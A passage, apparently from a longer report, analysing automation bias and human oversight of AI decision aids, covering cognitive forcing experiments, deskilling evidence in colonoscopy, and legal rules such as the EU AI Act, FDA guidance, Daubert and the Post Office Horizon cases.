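Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants decided how to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals, most of them with help from a simulated AI. Those who used the forcing designs accepted wrong advice less often than those who saw the AI's answer and explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking.

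Each version has a weakness. Waiting for the advice gives people time to think, but they may spend it looking at something else. Showing advice only on request leaves confident people's mistakes uncorrected, because they have little reason to ask. Answering first takes the most work, since the user has to solve every case unaided, and this may use up the time the AI was supposed to save.

Unlike the other approaches, answering first leaves a record of the person's initial judgment. An auditor who also has the correct answers can then count how many right answers staff abandoned after seeing the advice.

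The evidence from doctors is less encouraging than Buçinca's experiment. Participants in the eardrum study answered before seeing the advice, but still abandoned many right answers after seeing it. They might have done even worse if they had seen the advice immediately, but the study had no group that did.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that when a person answers before seeing the AI's advice, their reasoning and the AI's stay separate. A doctor who has diagnosed pneumonia and then sees the AI's diagnosis of a blood clot has to work backwards from that diagnosis to the evidence for it. They discuss, as one alternative, an AI that presents evidence for and against several diagnoses without recommending any. They did not test their argument about design.

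An early flight simulator study gives their argument some support. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots with an engine fire shut down the engine that wasn't burning when an automated checklist wrongly recommended it. Only 25% made that mistake with a traditional checklist, which presumably left more of the diagnosis to them.

### When people stick to their first answer

People who commit to an answer may also reject advice that would have corrected it. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that an AI is right in 90% of cases, a doctor is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the AI alone is right in 18 and the doctor alone in 8. The table compares three ways the doctor might respond when they disagree.

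| Doctor's response | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows half of all advice | 50% | 50% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Becomes more stubborn | 30% | 30% | 5.4 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Checks more carefully | 40% | 10% | 7.2 | 0.8 | 6.4 |

If cognitive forcing moved the doctor from the first row to the second, over-reliance would fall from 50% to 30%, but the doctor would be right less often. An experimenter who measured only how often people accepted wrong advice would call this a success. With these figures, forcing raises accuracy only if it reduces acceptance of wrong advice more than 2.25 times as much as it reduces acceptance of right advice.

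The dermatologists in Küper's study rejected 90% of the advice that would have corrected them. They may have anchored on their first answers, distrusted the AI, or both. Asking doctors for a probability or a list of possible diagnoses, instead of a single answer, might make it easier for them to change their minds. To test this, researchers would have to vary the form of the first answer and count how often doctors switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

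### Reflection machines and defeaters

A reflection machine questions users before they act on a system's output. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a medical version that Haselager and colleagues proposed. It might ask why the system reached its answer, point out that the patient is unusual, or ask the doctor to consider a less likely diagnosis.

A defeater is a reason against a system's output that the system displays beside it. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who proposed building defeaters into decision aids, distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the basis of the output, such as a warning that the scan was blurred. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different answer, such as a laboratory result that fits another disease better. Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters better suited to countering automation bias because they show the user the contrary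 evidence.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue philosophically for both tools but report no experiment with either. The closest evidence comes from two experiments on displays. Bansal's participants saw evidence for both answers, much as they would with a rebutting defeater. This reduced the harm from wrong advice but also the benefit from right advice. The coloured confidence signals that improved doctors' scores resemble undercutting defeaters, since a red signal gives a reason for doubt without suggesting another answer.

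Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that users have no time to reflect when a decision takes seconds. They also note that too many defeaters could overload users or lead them to ignore all of them, and that answering a machine's questions could become a formality. They suggest that unpredictable follow-up questions would make it harder to answer without thinking.

They also argue that people are less likely to defer to a reflection machine than to an ordinary aid, because it asks questions instead of stating facts. This is only partly convincing. The question "Have you considered a blood clot?" suggests to a doctor that a clot is possible, and could lead the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. If the machine asks the same question about every patient with a cough, the question doesn't help identify which diagnoses are wrong, and doctors may soon stop reading it.

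### How reliance can remove the ability to check

All of these methods depend on people having the skill to find an error. The cost model described earlier suggests how prolonged use of an aid could wear that skill away. In its starting case, a doctor who catches 80% of errors gains 4 from each check, at a cost of 2. If lack of practice reduces the catch rate to 30%, the gain falls to 1.5, which is less than the cost. The doctor then has a reason to stop checking, and gets even less practice.

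*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "deskilling", the loss of existing skills, from "upskilling inhibition", in which trainees may never acquire a skill because an AI does the work from the start. Experienced doctors may recover a lost skill with practice, but if nobody at a hospital ever learned the skill, no one there can teach it.

Their systematic review covers 22 works, of which six are interview studies and the rest are reviews, essays and opinion pieces. They draw 17 concerns from these works, including some about physical examination, diagnosis and communication with patients. The list can guide what researchers measure, but it is not evidence that doctors have lost these skills. The works also differ on whether over-reliance causes deskilling or results from it. In the cost model, over-reliance and deskilling each lead to the other.

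### Colonoscopy without the AI

Much better evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas and other growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others, as part of a randomised trial. The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

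The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after AI was introduced, to let doctors get used to the system. The last row of the table, which Scimex reports, covers examinations with AI.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Doctor found an adenoma |
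|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points between the two periods (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Changes in the patients' age and sex don't explain the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The odds of finding an adenoma in the second period were 0.73 times those in the first, or 0.69 times after adjusting for age and sex.

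Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination before (0.062) and after (0.063). These figures give no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, although such growths were too rare for a precise comparison.

The last row is harder to explain. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. Adding that to the original rate gives about 36%, but the clinics reached only 25.3% with AI. Lost skill could have cancelled the AI's benefit. Alternatively, the AI may help less in routine practice than in trials, or something else may have lowered detection on all days.

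Workload is one possible explanation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. The real increase was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic. Osmani adds that new technology often brings other changes to a clinic, which the researchers did not measure. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

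Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, suggested that doctors in randomised trials may also perform worse without AI because they have got used to having it. Comparing this work with their AI-assisted work would then exaggerate the AI's benefit. In Poland, the rate with AI was about three percentage points higher than on days without it, but about three points lower than the original rate. Either difference could be due to chance.

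van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offer a different interpretation. They suggest that doctors stop practising a task that a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this safe if the clinic preserves the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. In reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

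### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests their habits may have changed instead. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled less over the screen when the AI was on, which fits this idea. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a marker might search less actively on days without one. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking the doctors to search recorded colonoscopies as carefully as possible. If they did as well as before, they would still have the skill.

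Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
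|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Afterwards, they did about as well as they had at the start, once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after using the AI than before, and five did better.

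This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, and many of the adenomas missed in Poland may have been small. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Less experienced doctors normally improve over time, which could hide some loss of skill.

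Pedersen and colleagues also emphasise that the doctors in their study had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to maintain doctors' skills, and separate records of performance with and without it. The records are a good idea, because a clinic that looked only at AI-assisted results would not notice a decline. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that the unaided work is enough by itself. Its doctors already performed 47% of their examinations without AI, and if AI caused the decline, this did not prevent it. Practice might work better with feedback, for example on recorded examinations in which experts have marked every adenoma.

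### When a second person is an independent check

A second reader can catch what the first misses, but only if they don't both miss it for the same reason. Of the cancers that the AI missed in the eye-tracking study described earlier, a typical breast-screening reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI's prompts on the screen. The table applies these rates to 100 such cancers, assuming that the readers' errors are otherwise independent and that a cancer counts as found if either reader reports it.

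| Readers | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| One without AI | 29 |
| Two without AI | 8 |
| One with AI and one without | 18 |
| Two with AI | 37 |

Of the cancers the AI misses, two readers who both see its output miss more than one reader working alone. The real miss rates for pairs would be higher, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. In the MASAI trial, however, radiologists with AI support detected more cancers overall than two radiologists did with standard reading.

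Adding people didn't prevent errors among Skitka's pairs of students, or in Baker's simulated teams when the cue was wrong. In both experiments, everyone saw the same output. To provide an independent check, the second person should reach a conclusion before seeing the output or the first person's answer, preferably using other evidence. Two nurses who read the same decoded sentence are not independent, even if they never speak to each other, so a blink from the patient is better evidence than the second nurse's agreement.

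A second reader can also make the first one less careful. In the cost model, a check that catches 80% of errors costs 2 and prevents an expected loss of 4. If a colleague will catch 80% of whatever the first reader misses, the first reader's check prevents an expected loss of only 0.8. That is less than the check costs, so neither reader will check if both reason this way.

### Accountability and workload

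Accountability helped Skitka's participants only when they were held accountable for accuracy or overall performance, so an organisation that judges staff by the number of cases they close should not expect the same benefit. Accountability can also lead people to give more weight to irrelevant information as well as relevant information, as Tetlock and Boettger found in a 1989 study cited by Jovchevski and colleagues.

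Staff who have to justify only their disagreements with a system may agree with it to protect themselves. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London told Science Media Centre that a doctor who might have to defend overruling an AI could see agreement as less risky. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes Sokol's recommendation that clinicians record a reason whether they accept or reject an output, and that "the system said so" not count as a reason.

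People can be held accountable for outcomes only if someone learns what those outcomes were. A colonoscopy clinic can track cancers that appear after an examination found none. But when a decoder gets a patient's sentence wrong, staff may never learn what the patient meant, so they can be held accountable only for how they checked the sentence before acting on it.

None of this helps people who have no time to check. Jovchevski and colleagues cite reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender had proposed in Gaza. They don't count the resulting errors as automation bias if the analysts could not reasonably have verified the targets in that time. The same problem can arise in an office, where an official who receives 200 outputs a day would need ten hours to check them all if a proper check takes three minutes. The employer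 would have to hire more staff, send each official fewer cases, or choose which outputs to check and accept errors in the rest.

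## Legal duties of human oversight and rules of evidence

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which mentions automation bias by name, will soon require some employers in the EU to give staff the training and authority to check a system's outputs. Courts address over-reliance by deciding which machine outputs a judge or jury may consider. The oversight duties and the Post Office case below concern AI and ordinary software, while the ban on inferring emotions, UNESCO's Recommendation and the Semrau case bear directly on brain recordings.

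### What Article 14 requires

The Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing and many medical devices. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that develops or markets a system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

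- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

The item on automation bias requires only awareness of the bias, so a provider might claim that a warning in the manual is enough. However, Skitka's students still followed wrong directives after learning that their aid could fail. A regulator could reply that the Article also requires oversight to be effective.

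The Act's description of automation bias fits commission errors better than omission errors, because it refers to relying on "the output". A regulator could treat "no tumour found" as an output, but it would be harder to treat the absence of an alert as one. The duty to help people notice malfunctions covers part of this gap.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An official with 200 outputs to check and no time to do so could argue that the employer has not provided the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum time per case.

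The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The two people also don't have to use different evidence, so if both compare the same two photographs, they may make the same mistake, as the software and the security contractor apparently did in Robert Williams's case.

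### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
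| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A speech BCI or an EEG test for awareness would probably belong in the second row if its maker sold it as a medical device that needs outside approval. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older test indefinitely without being covered by the oversight rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

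The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now only have to take measures to support its development. The practical effect may be small, because there is little evidence that general teaching about AI prevents over-reliance.

### The ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series.

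The ban's text doesn't mention EEG or any other kind of recording. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret it as covering inferences from biometric data and list EEG as a source of such data. Under this interpretation, an employer who uses an EEG headset to detect anger or anxiety in staff is breaking the law. The guidelines also apply the ban to job applicants.

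This reading is open to challenge. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's preamble ties "biometric data" to the definition in EU data protection law, which covers only data that can identify a particular person. If a court adopted that definition, a headset that inferred mood but could not identify its wearer might fall outside the ban. But a court could also note that the ban itself never mentions biometric data. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

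The guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing fraud, and "medical" doesn't include monitoring staff for stress or burnout.

The ban does not cover fatigue, which the Act's preamble classes as a physical state, but it does cover attention. Nora Santalu, a lawyer writing in the IAPP's *Neurotechnologies under the EU AI Act*, notes that the guidelines count attention, boredom and lying among emotions and intentions. The legality of a reading therefore depends on its label and purpose, not on its accuracy. A haulage company could use EEG to warn drivers that they are tired, but might break the law by using the same kind of recording to score office staff on their attention. Santalu points out that fatigue and attention are hard to separate, since tired people are also less attentive.

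Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk, so the oversight duties will apply to it. Santalu suggests, more speculatively, that emotion recognition could include a P300 test offered in court. But recognising a murder weapon isn't obviously an emotion or an intention, and a police P300 test fits better under the Act's separate high-risk entry for polygraphs and similar tools.

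### FDA guidance and the UNESCO Recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a clinician's ability to check a recommendation to help decide whether it regulates the software at all. Under a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, laboratory test signals, or patterns from a device that records signals.
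- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. To meet the last one, the software or its labelling should explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how the developer validated it. The FDA does not extend the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, because the clinician may have too little time to review the basis for a recommendation.

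In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA warned that people are more likely to over-rely on software that gives one answer instead of several options. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The condition requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so a program could satisfy it with a clear explanation that most doctors never open. Failing the condition makes software a device, which usually means more regulation, but doesn't make it illegal. This is reasonable, since outside checks matter more when the user can't check. EEG decoders used for diagnosis or treatment fail the first condition because they analyse recorded signals, so they remain devices however well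 their outputs are explained.

UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Its clearest advice on decisions based on neural data is about employment. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for explicit consent and full transparency. Consent protects employees' privacy, but a headset can still misread someone who freely agreed to wear it.

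| Text | Legally binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, oversight duties | Yes | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, ban on inferring emotions | Yes | In force since February 2025 |
| Commission guidelines on the ban | No | Published in February 2025 |
| FDA guidance | No, but the statute it interprets is | Revised in January 2026 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | No | Adopted in November 2025 |

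### The objection that oversight rules legitimise bad systems

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the person in charge of catching mistakes.

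Suppose an agency makes 100,000 benefit decisions with a system that is wrong in 10% of cases. If lawmakers assume that staff will catch 90% of the errors, they expect 1,000 wrong decisions to remain. If staff actually catch 30%, 7,000 remain. The lawmakers might have rejected the system if they had known that 7,000 errors would remain.

Oversight can also shift blame onto the person doing the overseeing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been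 looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road, but the NTSB also criticised Uber for failing to guard against drivers becoming complacent, a foreseeable result of the job.

Under the AI Act, a human role can make a system lawful. The Act bans AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. It doesn't ban systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The European Commission says anything used to take a system outside the ban must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so an officer's signature on a risk score should not be enough.

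The Court of Justice has taken a similar approach to data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 it ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to lend. A company can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass the score along.

Green proposes that institutions, rather than individual overseers, should be responsible. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his proposal. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and evaluate it, and the public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. Green would require the justification to include evidence that the proposed human oversight works.

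### Testing and resourcing oversight

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that Green has described oversight done badly. An organisation can measure how well its staff catch errors, then give them more time, better evidence or fewer cases.

One way to test whether staff catch a system's errors is to mix cases with known answers into their normal workload. Suppose a benefits office plants 50 wrong recommendations and staff catch 40. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. The office should also count the correct recommendations that staff reject, and compare how staff perform using the system with how staff and the system each perform alone. Planted cases must not affect real claimants, and staff shouldn't be able to recognise them.

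If the staff fail, the office can reduce their caseload and test again. If they still fail, the office should stop using the system or stop presenting the staff as a safeguard. Testing staff this way answers much of Green's objection, although it can't show whether an agency should use an algorithm for that purpose at all.

The AI Act doesn't prescribe such a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias, and suggests that testing for compliance will be complex. A regulator under pressure may prefer to check that a training course took place, which is easy to document but gives little evidence of how many errors staff catch.

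Testing is even harder for decoded speech, because a hospital must know what the patient meant to say before it can count the errors that nurses miss. Giving staff more time won't help unless they have something to check the output against.

### Daubert and the Semrau case

Courts can exclude unreliable evidence before anyone has a chance to defer to it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for screening scientific testimony. It suggested several questions a judge might ask:

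- Can someone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, usually through publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do standards control how examiners carry it out?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

No single answer is decisive. Since December 2023, the federal rule has stated explicitly that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. Some state courts still rely mainly on general acceptance, a test from a 1923 case in which a court rejected an early lie detector based on blood pressure.

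In *United States v. Semrau*, the court applied these questions to a brain scan. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies treated nursing-home patients, faced charges of defrauding public health insurance programmes. To support his claim that any billing errors were honest mistakes, his lawyers offered fMRI tests by Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, a company that sold fMRI lie detection.

Laken scanned Semrau about two billing practices and reported that he was truthful about the first and deceptive about the second. Laken blamed the second result on fatigue, scanned Semrau again on that topic and reported that he was truthful. The magistrate judge noted that this repeat appeared to break Laken's own protocol. Repeating only the unfavourable test also makes it more likely that a liar will pass. If a scan wrongly clears 20% of liars, and errors are independent, allowing a second attempt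 raises that share to 36%.

Researchers had tested the method in published laboratory experiments, but its error rate in real cases was unknown. The participants had little to lose and lied because the researchers told them to. Semrau was 63, older than the people in the studies, and faced prison. Laken also acknowledged that he couldn't tell whether Semrau's answer to any particular question was true, only whether his answers on a topic were truthful overall.

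Laboratory results were uneven too. In a 2009 experiment by Kozel, Laken and colleagues, some participants committed a mock act of sabotage. The test identified all 9 who had, but cleared only 5 of the 15 who had not. At those rates, if half of the people tested were guilty, only 60% of those who failed the test would be guilty.

The trial court excluded the scans, the jury convicted Semrau of health-care fraud, and the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the exclusion in 2012. India's Selvi judgment mainly concerned whether the state could force someone to take a brain test. Semrau had volunteered, so the issues in his case were the scans' reliability and the risk that they would unfairly influence the jury. That risk may be exaggerated, since EEG evidence influenced Shen's mock jurors much less than the rest of the case did, but the unknown error rate was reason enough to exclude the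 scans.

Screening can harm innocent defendants by excluding a correct test that would have helped to clear them. It also works only if a judge recognises the evidence as scientific, and courts usually apply much lighter checks to ordinary computer records.

### The Post Office and the computer presumption

In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it was burdensome and did little good. The older presumption that machines work properly then applied to computers too.

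The change came just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon, a branch accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

Seema Misra ran a post office in West Byfleet, Surrey. At her trial in 2010 she argued that Horizon might have caused the shortfall of about £74,000 in her accounts. The Post Office called a Fujitsu engineer to defend the system, and the jury convicted her of theft. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and those of 38 others in 2021.

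The High Court had already found in 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing most of the remaining convictions by statute.

A court that presumes the computer is right because it usually is makes the base-rate error described earlier, since prosecutors don't select cases at random. Suppose that in one year, bugs create a false shortfall in 50 of 10,000 branches and theft creates a real one in another 50. Horizon would be right about 99.5% of branches, but half of the shortfalls it reported would be false.

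A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. Subpostmasters rarely had any, because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the error logs. Under the *Daubert* approach, the side offering scientific evidence has to establish its reliability, whereas under the presumption the other side has to find the fault, even when the organisation that runs the computer could check far more easily.

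It is uncertain how much of the injustice the presumption itself caused. The Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's problems and disclose them to defendants. With full disclosure, more defendants could have rebutted the presumption. But the presumption lets prosecutors benefit from not looking for faults, and a rule that makes them prove reliability gives them a reason to look.

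Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the subpostmasters, and several computer scientists have proposed a compromise. The side relying on a computer would first disclose its known bugs, error reports and security records. If these raised doubts, that side would have to prove that the relevant output was reliable. Most cases would never reach the second stage, which partly addresses the Law Commission's concern about cost.

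In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The consultation closed that April and did not itself change the law. The ministry proposed to exclude routine digital material, such as text messages and photographs, from any reform and to focus on evidence generated by software. A decoded sentence would be hard to put in either category because it looks like a text message from the patient, but a language model may have supplied some of its words.
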